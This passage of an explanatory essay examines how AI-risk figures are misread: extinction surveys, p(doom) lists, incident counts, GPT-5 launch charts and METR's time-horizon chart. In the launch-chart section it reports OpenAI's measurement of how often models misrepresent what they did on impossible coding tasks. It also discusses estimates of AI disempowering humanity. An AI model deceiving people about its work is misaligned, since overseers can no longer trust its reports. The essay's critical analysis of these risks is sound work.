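The figures are also sensitive to different people's answers. If the most worried researcher says 20% instead of 80%, the mean falls by half, to about 6%, and the other figures stay the same. If the researcher with the middle answer says 10% instead of 5%, the median doubles and "nearly half" becomes "most", while the mean rises by only about half a percentage point.

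Much the same happens with real answers because people favour round numbers. In 2023, about 340 of the 661 people who answered the question about control gave 10% or more. If ten of them had given less than 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%.

The chart's label, "10% or higher", is correct, but the text of the survey's 2024 preprint says that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The median was exactly 10%, so no more than half can have done so. The peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), repeats the error.

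News coverage erred in both directions. IT Brew (2024) reported that experts gave "only" an average estimate of 5% for extinction from AI advances, but that was the median, and the mean was three times as high. WebJosh's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reported that 58% of researchers believed in a 5% chance, when 58% had given 5% or more. Gizmodo reprinted one of the survey's charts with a caption about "some researchers" who gave at least a 10% chance, without saying how many. Such charts are easy to misread because the bars show the percentage of people who gave at least a certain percentage of risk, so a bar that reaches 51% beside the words "human extinction" looks like a 51% chance of extinction.

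### Who answered

Another common objection is that people who worry about AI would be more likely to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

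The team also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. The journal version's abstract says that "most groups responded at similar rates", which understates these differences. The differences probably had little effect on the results, though. Industry and academia had the same median, and 59% of the highly cited researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants.

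None of these tests can tell us what the 85% who didn't respond think. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and says that paying some respondents much more than $50 would help to measure the remaining bias. As a rough illustration, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the 51% in the survey would correspond to about 35% of everyone invited. It would then be wrong to say that "half of researchers" hold this view, though a third is still a large share.

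The reply about dropouts is weaker for the survey that Harris and Raskin used. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, and the direct extinction questions came near the end. If everyone who left early would have answered below 10%, the share at or above 10% would have been about 36%. The best defence of the 2022 figure is that a survey with far fewer dropouts reproduced it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions and to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to *reduce* bias. That is a fair answer about motives.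 It doesn't change the fact that someone had to choose the questions, and other surveys chose differently:

- In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers answered a similar question about long-run outcomes, and their median for an extremely bad one was 2%.
- In 2022, 36% of 327 language researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
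- In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end".

A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 survey but had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its own survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### What "5%" means

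Respondents who type 5% may mean "very unlikely" and be willing to accept a far smaller number. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. They first showed one group the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

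Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are too high to plausibly be attempts at expressing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, even though they have had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events.

This addresses the rounding problem fairly well, but it does less to address the possibility that many people have no settled number in mind and make one up to suit the question. The survey contains some evidence for that possibility, since two nearly identical questions, about when AI could do all *tasks* and all *occupations*, produced dates about 70 years apart.

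Grace doesn't claim much precision. The FAQ calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable", and admits that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. It defends the narrower conclusion that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field was, but thousands of answers show otherwise. Grace told *New Scientist*, in a remark that WebJosh reprinted, that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. The survey supports that conclusion well, but no version of the question has had a median above 10%, so it doesn't support the 2025 *Times* headline "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", which Grace lists among her press coverage.

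### Experts against forecasters

AI researchers know their field, but most have no record of forecasting anything. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, set specialists beside "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting world events. Participants made forecasts, spent months exchanging arguments and then revised their numbers. Grace and colleagues give their median estimates that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

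| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts (15) | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' estimate is about eight times that of the superforecasters. Both would appear close to zero on a linear axis from 0% to 100%, but nearly a factor of ten apart on a logarithmic axis. The intervals show uncertainty about each group's median, so readers can infer little from them about how widely the group's members disagreed, and nothing about whether the group was right.

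The experts' 3% is closer to the AI Impacts survey results than it looks. The survey median for the next 100 years was 5%, but the surveys counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should raise the answer. The tournament asked only about extinction. AI researchers and the tournament's AI experts may well hold similar views, and the main disagreement is between these two groups and the superforecasters.

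The superforecasters' track record is a reason to listen to them, but they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Their record on AI is poor so far. They gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the forecasting tournament's domain experts gave it about 9%. AI did so in July 2025. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, though they could underestimate AI's capabilities and still be right that people will survive it.

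### Lists of "p(doom)"

A "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", is one person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Journalists and campaigners collect these estimates in lists, although the people listed were not all asked the same question, as they would be in a survey. The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with the post's warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate with those of other well-known figures. Two of the rows below come from *AI Industry Leaders*, a list published by the campaign group ControlAI, and one comes from an earlier Axios article, *Behind the Curtain* (2024).

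| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causing human extinction | no date in Axios |
| Elon Musk, February 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | no date given |
| Elon Musk, March 2025 | 10% to 20% | killer robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years |
| Dario Amodei, as reported in 2024 | 10% to 25% | AI destroying humanity | no date in Axios |
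| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | no date in Axios |

The numbers look alike, and a bar chart of them would suggest broad agreement. But the bars would have no common meaning. If Hubinger's 10% for one decade applied to every later decade as well, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% for all time might put it at only 1% or 2% for the next decade. This example assumes a constant rate, but the danger could be concentrated in the few years when AI overtakes people. If two people give the same number without a time frame, readers can't tell which estimate is more alarming.

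The estimates also cover different outcomes. Things could go really, really badly in many ways that leave most people alive, so the two rows for Amodei don't show whether his view changed between the articles. Another list, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, includes someone's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment methods. That can't go on the same axis as an estimate that allows for companies finding those methods or governments stopping the companies.

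These lists are good evidence that people at the top of the industry take the danger seriously. They can't be used to estimate the average or range of expert opinion, because their compilers choose whom to include and people who think the risk is negligible rarely announce a number.

Axios also used an aeroplane comparison, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. This comparison is closer than Raskin's because Hubinger works on safety at a company that builds AI systems. Axios noted that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. A passenger would take the figure for a failure rate, but would have little reason to feel reassured on learning that the head of safety did not know the risk.

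### Counting incidents

Charts of AI incidents count events that have already happened, so they seem to avoid these problems. The public AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of AI systems allegedly causing or nearly causing harm. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Stanford's AI Index plots the yearly totals. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents in 2023, and its 2025 edition reported 233 in 2024, which it described as a 56.4% increase.

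Going from 123 to 233 would be a rise of 89%. A rise of 56.4% implies that the 2025 edition counted about 149 incidents for 2023, so the editors had apparently added 26 more since the previous edition. The lower growth rate uses a single version of the database, but it compares a year the editors had plenty of time to complete with one that had only just ended. The higher rate compares both years soon after they ended, but it would exaggerate the growth if the editors had become quicker at adding new cases.

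Changing the source can matter even more. The 2023 edition of the Index used a different collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which also includes controversies, and showed 260 entries for 2021. The next edition's figures imply about 93 incidents for 2022. The Index didn't join the two series, but a reader who did would see a fall of almost two-thirds in a year and wrongly conclude that AI had become much safer.

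Even with fixed rules, a count mixes at least three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events that reach the database.

The two invented cases below both produce a rise of 56%.

| | Use | Harmful events per use | Share that reaches the database | Reported incidents | Actual harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer systems, more reporting | × 2 | × 0.6 | × 1.3 | × 1.56 | × 1.2 |
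| Riskier systems, less reporting | × 2 | × 1.3 | × 0.6 | × 1.56 | × 2.6 |

In the first case, harm per use has fallen by 40%, but total harm has risen by a fifth. In the second, harm per use has risen and total harm has more than doubled. The chart would look the same in both cases. The 2024 Index acknowledged part of the problem, saying that the increase probably reflected both wider use and greater awareness, and that earlier incidents might have gone unreported. It is therefore a misreading to call the chart proof that AI is becoming more dangerous, or to dismiss the whole rise as better reporting.

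To separate the three, a chart would need to divide incidents by a measure of use, as crash statistics for driverless cars divide by miles driven. It would also need to count a type of incident that is always recorded, under rules that don't change. Severity needs its own chart, because the database counts an embarrassing chatbot answer and a death as one incident each. Reporting requirements like those in California's SB 53 should make future records more complete, which will raise the totals even if AI does no more harm than before.

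## Bars that do not match their numbers: company launch charts

Two charts in OpenAI's livestream for the launch of GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, had bars that didn't match the numbers printed on them. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed this out the same day.

### A wrong drawing and a wrong number

The first chart appeared five minutes into the video and showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. GPT-5's bar had two parts. The lower part was its score when it answered directly, and the full height was its score when it could reason first, which OpenAI calls "thinking".

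| Model | Printed score | Correct height (GPT-5 with thinking = 100) | Height in the livestream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | 100 | tallest |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 70 | above o3 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 92 | same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 41 | same as o3 |

The chart printed the correct numbers but drew the bars incorrectly. GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points. If GPT-4o's bar was the correct height, o3's was less than half as tall as it should have been, which made GPT-5 look 2.4 times as good as o3. GPT-5 without thinking also had a taller bar than o3, even though it scored 16 points lower.

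The second chart, shown half an hour into the video, compared the models' deception rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which models get coding tasks with an obstacle they can't overcome, such as missing network access, and OpenAI measures how often their replies misrepresent what they did. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%. Yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall as GPT-5's, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

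This time the bar was the right height but had the wrong label. OpenAI's website gave the figure as 16.5%, and o3's 47.4% is about 2.9 times that. One reader on Hacker News had already come close, judging that GPT-5's bar reached about 15% and suspecting that someone had typed 50 instead of 15. Another proposed 5.0%, but o3's bar would then have been more than nine times as tall as GPT-5's.

The number printed on OpenAI's launch chart made GPT-5 look three times as deceptive as OpenAI had measured. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly said the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was.

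### What the evidence shows about intent

Kellogg posted the coding chart on Bluesky, saying that OpenAI had already corrected it, and added the deception chart an hour later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to a "mega chart screwup" on X, and the company apologised from its own account for an "unintentional chart crime". Altman gave a fuller explanation the next day in a Reddit question session, reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*. He said that the numbers on one slide were accurate and the bars wrong, while "on another slide we screwed up numbers". The cause was human error by people who "were working late and were very tired".

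Accounts differ on whether the launch post ever contained the faulty charts. Tech.co wrote that OpenAI had edited the post to fix them. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, Altman maintained that the post and the system card had been accurate. The post has no correction note.

Carelessness explains the two slides better than a plan to deceive. The coding chart made GPT-5 look better, but the false number on the deception chart made GPT-5 look worse than o3, the model it was replacing. Another pair of bars on the deception chart, 9% for GPT-5 and 86.7% for o3, was drawn to scale. OpenAI had also printed the correct scores on the faulty coding bars, so anyone could compare the scores with the bar heights.

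It is still possible that somebody noticed the coding bars and let them pass because the mistake favoured the company. OpenAI hasn't explained why the bars didn't match the data. As a Hacker News reader objected, ordinary charting software draws the bar and prints the label from the same number, so someone probably edited the charts by hand. Many people joked that GPT-5 had made them, and the only evidence that it hadn't is Altman's word. PC Gamer thought a conspiracy unlikely but saw complacency, and noted that the original video, with the faulty charts, was still on YouTube.

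### What the corrected chart left open

The bars in the corrected coding chart have the right heights. Under the chart, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that all runs used a fixed set of 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the 23 omitted tasks by name and explains that their solutions did not reliably pass on the company's computers. Leaving them out is defensible, because a task that a correct answer can fail is a poor test of any model. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is also fair, because OpenAI tested both on the same 477 tasks.

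The comparison with other companies is harder to defend. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, and PC Gamer reported suspicions that OpenAI had dropped a few inconvenient tasks to beat it. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, which means it solved about 357. On the full benchmark, it would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. To stay ahead of Claude, it needed to solve 16 of the 23, a slightly lower success rate than it achieved on the other 477. Leaving out the 23 tasks could therefore have put GPT-5 ahead, or it could have made no difference to the order.

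The missing confidence interval matters more than the missing tasks. With about 500 tasks, chance makes each score uncertain by roughly four points either way, so a 0.4-point lead over Claude is almost no evidence that GPT-5 is better. The 5.8-point lead over o3 is probably real, since both models attempted the same tasks. OpenAI still called GPT-5 "state-of-the-art" based on its 74.9% score, beside a chart that showed only OpenAI's models. If the chart had included Claude, the two models would have looked tied.

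GPT-5 also received a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed this and said the same prompt didn't help o3. Giving each model the set-up that suits it is a reasonable way to measure how well it can do. But OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5 without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the 5.8 points came from it. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI describes as "the upper bound of what a user might experience" in ChatGPT.

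The choice of rival can change a result even among one company's models. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on two sets of questions. Its detailed results also include GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering:

| Share of claims that were wrong | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
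| FActScore | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 on two tests and much better on the third. o3 was the natural comparison because OpenAI treats it as the predecessor of GPT-5's thinking version. But o3 was also unusually prone to errors, which made GPT-5's improvement over it look like a bigger advance than it was.

A cut-off axis can give the same impression as the livestream's coding chart, even if every bar is drawn correctly. If the axis starts at 65% instead of zero, GPT-5's bar is 9.9 points tall and o3's is 4.1, so GPT-5 again looks 2.4 times as good. The designer would have to leave out GPT-4o, which scored below 65%. People compare bars by their length, so a bar chart should start at zero. A dot chart doesn't need to, and when every score is between 90% and 95%, starting at zero would hide the differences readers want to see.

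### Two launches in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 with a chart of score against cost on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In that chart, Sonnet 5 trailed the larger Opus 4.8. Anthropic replaced the chart the same day. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the first version used a simpler methodology than the company's standard one for such tests. In the new chart, Sonnet 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to the pricier Opus* (2026) reported in an update. The Decoder still wondered whether Sonnet 5 was a better deal if it used more tokens to reach that score.

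The new set-up gave the model up to 10 million tokens and better ways of using its tools, and the cost axis now ran to $50 instead of about $10. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach accepted that the new method might be better but objected that the public had to compare screenshots. Schmalbach wanted Anthropic to publish both charts, both sets of data and the exact differences in method. Anthropic's dated note is better than a silent replacement, and the first chart may well have understated the model's performance. But keeping the old chart beside the new one would have shown buyers how much the result depends on tools and token budget.

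When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 that September, it ran its own model on the coding benchmark DeepSWE but took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. Four companies released models in the same week, and their announcements gave DeepSWE scores of 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objected that these scores look like a leaderboard but don't come from one controlled experiment.

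Set-ups differ enough to matter. The same models had very different scores in Anthropic's and Meta's tables:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On OSWorld, the two figures for one model differ by 7.1 points, nearly as much as the 8-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable on DeepSWE. In an older case that Marie cites, researchers improved the software around GPT-4 Turbo and raised its score by 10.7 points.

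Marie objects that a company may tune its new model carefully but represent its rivals by older or lower-effort results. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, which can be fairer than testing a competitor's model badly. Meta's table isn't clear evidence of such uneven treatment, because Meta disclosed where its figures came from and, on AutomationBench, gave the rivals far higher scores than Anthropic had given them.

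Changing a model's effort setting can affect its score more than the gap between competing models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher on a benchmark of office work at its highest setting than at its lowest, using about eight times as many tokens. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the high-effort version's work about 91% of the time. A chart that compares one model at its maximum setting with another at its default could therefore make the first look far better even if the two are equal.

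Anthropic's charts for Opus 5 handled this better, since they plotted several effort levels against cost. On two benchmarks, they showed the model doing slightly worse at maximum effort than one level down, as The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5* noted. One of the two, Frontier-Bench, has only 74 tasks, according to LLM Reference's *Frontier-Bench v0.1*. With so few tasks, a score of 44% could be uncertain by as much as 11 points either way, so the drop may be due to chance alone.

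### Why OpenAI could fix its charts in hours

Viewers could see the contradiction in the GPT-5 charts without outside data. Harder-to-see errors in trend charts have lasted much longer. The misplaced point on the AI 2027 graph remained for two months before titotal pointed it out, because finding it required METR's figures. METR's own calculation error lasted until March 2026.

OpenAI also had the correct numbers ready, and they did not make GPT-5 look worse. The model still came first on the coding chart, and its reported deception rate fell from 50% to 16.5%. The AI 2027 forecasters had no such replacement ready for their curve.

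Most disputes over trend charts are about framing choices, which have no single correct version. Redrawing METR's chart can't settle whether 50% is the right success rate, or whose working hours should count. The GPT-5 coding chart had both bars that didn't match their numbers and a disputed framing choice. OpenAI corrected the bars almost at once, but on 11 August people were still arguing about the 23 missing tasks.

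## How charts lose their caveats in media and policy documents

OpenAI could fix its bars within hours, but correcting a chart at the source doesn't change the copies other people have already made. METR's time-horizon chart, which measures tasks by how long they take people, is the best-documented case, because METR published its caveats and kept a dated list of changes. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) called the chart "a Rorschach test for AI". Optimists have used it to argue that machines will soon be able to do most skilled work, and people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. METR didn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

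### Three readings that METR rejects

People often misread a time horizon as how long an AI system can work by itself. A course page called *AI task horizons*, which offers an interactive version of the chart, describes the data as predictions of how long agents "can operate before encountering failures". METR rejects this reading on its chart page, because the hours measure task difficulty and agents usually work much faster than people.

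An agent can also run for longer than its time horizon. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that each take a person an hour. An agent might work through them for days, but METR would count this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent and many people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

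Another misreading extends the chart from software to work in general. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique on Gary Marcus's newsletter, acknowledged that the METR paper made no such claim, and blamed social media posts for the "unwarranted leap". The paper's original title may have contributed. Kwa and colleagues first called it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and a later version is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The added word puts the most important limit in the title, which everyone who cites the paper has to copy.

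That limit matters more for some kinds of work than others. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* pointed to OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73% of them, and the best AI systems of the time at a little over 40%. Yet the same systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. These results don't contradict METR's chart, but a reader who took an hour on its axis to mean an hour of any human work would have misjudged how well AI systems could do these tasks.

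The third misreading is that people can hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, and writing the instructions and checking the result take c minutes. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, delegating takes

c + (1 − p) × t

minutes on average. That saves time only if c is less than p × t. For a one-hour task at 50% success, instructions and checking must take less than half an hour. A task well above the horizon can also be worth delegating. By METR's formula, GPT-5 has about a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so trying it saves time on average if the overhead is less than about two hours and ten minutes.

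This assumes the person notices every failure. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, Kwa thought a model might need to succeed at least 98% of the time before automation was worthwhile. Kwa also warned that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can automate. A better model may need half as many interventions, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To turn horizons into an estimate of time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

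Very long horizons are hard to interpret as well as to measure. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works for three years without any. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so Kwa concluded that there was "no right answer".

### How far the clarifications travelled

On 5 February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which explains what a time horizon is and how people misread it. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Kwa expected the "hype machine" to strip out the caveats no matter what METR did.

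METR kept publishing caveats anyway. It opened a dedicated page for the chart the day after the article appeared. The page now has the raw data, a log of changes and answers to common misreadings. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended Huckins's article as "particularly nuanced". In March METR corrected its calculation error, and in May it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours to the chart itself. This last change probably helped casual readers the most, because a screenshot of the chart may include the warning but won't include the answers further down the page.

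The March correction shows how slowly even a simple change can spread. In February, METR announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of more than 14 hours. A correction on 3 March lowered this to about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, used the new figure two days later, with its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 17 March, Thompson published an article on how people misunderstand the chart. It opened with the February figure of "more than 14 hours" and gave no success rate or interval. The sentence accurately reported METR's February announcement, but readers would have taken 14 hours as the current estimate. Leaving out the interval mattered much more than the two-hour difference, because the interval's upper end is about 12 times its lower end.

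Thompson noted that these were "computing tasks", a caveat that many accounts leave out. The article also argued that the chart still has large implications when read more carefully, and that AI's future is likely to be more chaotic than sceptics believe but less economically important than most enthusiasts predict.

Specialist sources also simplify. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first says that each model's duration comes from "the longest task that the model can complete", and then gives the correct method. Using the longest completed task would produce far higher numbers, because models sometimes complete tasks much longer than their horizons.

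AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a summary of Huckins's article, gave the least accurate account. It described METR's plot as a "bar chart" that counts the hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. The chart actually plots dots on a scale of hours, and most of the tasks involve ordinary software work.

METR's November update led to a subtler error. Newsroom America gave the original doubling time as four months instead of seven, and Faisal (2026) made the same mistake two days later in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Someone may have confused METR's rate for recent models with its headline rate. Newsroom America relied on two summaries of a second MIT Technology Review article, so its readers were at least three steps from METR's data.

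The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, the original trend, which doubled every seven months, would have put it at about 7 hours, and a four-month doubling time would have put it at 32. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. Readers who mistakenly believed that the original doubling time was four months would have thought AI was progressing about as expected, and Faisal wrote that the exponential trend "has not broken". The result was actually nearly four times what the original trend predicted. METR had also changed its tasks, however, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

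Faisal's November 2026 headline about "a week's worth" of work omitted the success rate and the type of work. METR's 27-hour horizon is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and a model with that horizon would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks if success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5. But the rest of the headline, "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test", kept the question that MIT Technology Review had treated as central, which is how far progress on work that a program can check carries over to work that it can't. Two years of criticism of the chart had focused heavily on that question.

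### From a scientific assessment to a policy brief

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably the most authoritative document written for governments that uses the time-horizon data. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts wrote it, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. It came out in February, shortly before a summit in India that it was meant to inform. Accounts of the report gave very different impressions of what AI could do.

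The press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, said leading systems had become able to "autonomously complete some software engineering" tasks. The think tank BISI dropped the word "some" in its *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which said AI "can now autonomously complete software engineering tasks requiring multiple hours of human programmer time". The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* said that if software task lengths kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027.

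In one account, AI could already do multi-hour tasks, while in the other this was a year or more away. Both can be right, because they seem to use different success rates. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of over two hours at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 3 hours 20 minutes in May 2027. According to the report's summary, agents could "reliably" complete coding tasks of about half an hour, which also fits the 80% figures. Neither BISI nor the Irish Examiner gave a success rate, so someone who read both would have had no way to resolve the apparent contradiction.

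Leaving out the success rate had little effect on BISI's main conclusion, that AI capabilities were growing faster than the means of managing them, because time horizons at both rates had been rising quickly. The omission matters more for decisions about particular work, such as whether a government department can let an agent change its software without review, since at 50% success half the changes would be wrong.

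The report itself warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice, and often seem to overstate usefulness. It also limited its comparison with human experts to "standardised evaluations". The introduction was less precise, saying that AI systems "answer PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts" without specifying which questions or which experts.

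BISI also reported that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols". The figure comes from the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), in which Götting and colleagues gave written questions to virologists and AI models. o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. This result is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a policymaker would probably not guess from BISI's sentence that o3 got more than half the questions wrong, or that the test involved no laboratory work.

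The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used METR's method to estimate time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, kept far more of the caveats. The chart's caption in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the 80% success rate and describes the set of tasks as "narrow". The text adds that the models could use at most 2.5 million tokens and that the fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

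AISI's results soon justified that caution. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI declined to say whether these results were exceptions or the start of a new trend. A briefing with only the November figure would have been badly out of date within three months.

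*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, recommends the chart as the one indicator to track for officials who have time for only one. The explainer covers the 50% success rate and keeps the word "software" in its key message, which is that AI's ability to solve complex software tasks "without human oversight" is growing exponentially. That message is mostly accurate, but the recommendation is weak because an official who follows only one indicator has nothing to compare it with. A second indicator that measures real work, such as the share of AI-written fixes that software maintainers would accept, would show when benchmark results diverge from practical usefulness.

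Policy documents can also understate what AI can do as they age. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about ten times as long a year later. The Irish Examiner relayed the report's finding that AI systems could not carry out lengthy projects autonomously. An official who quotes that finding in late 2026 may be as misleading as a headline writer who omits the success rate. The United Nations plans to have its own scientific panel on AI publish regular assessments and shorter thematic briefs, a schedule better suited to figures that change this quickly.

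### A doubling time that outlived its data

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute is an older example of the same problem. The figure described the largest training runs from 2012 to 2017. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still used it in a January 2022 policy brief, *AI and Compute*, but they soundly concluded from it that the trend could not last. They calculated that if the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by 2026.

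The following month, Sevilla and colleagues published their longer series, which showed a doubling time of about six months since 2010. The first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, used a growth rate of about four times a year, which is equivalent to doubling every six months.

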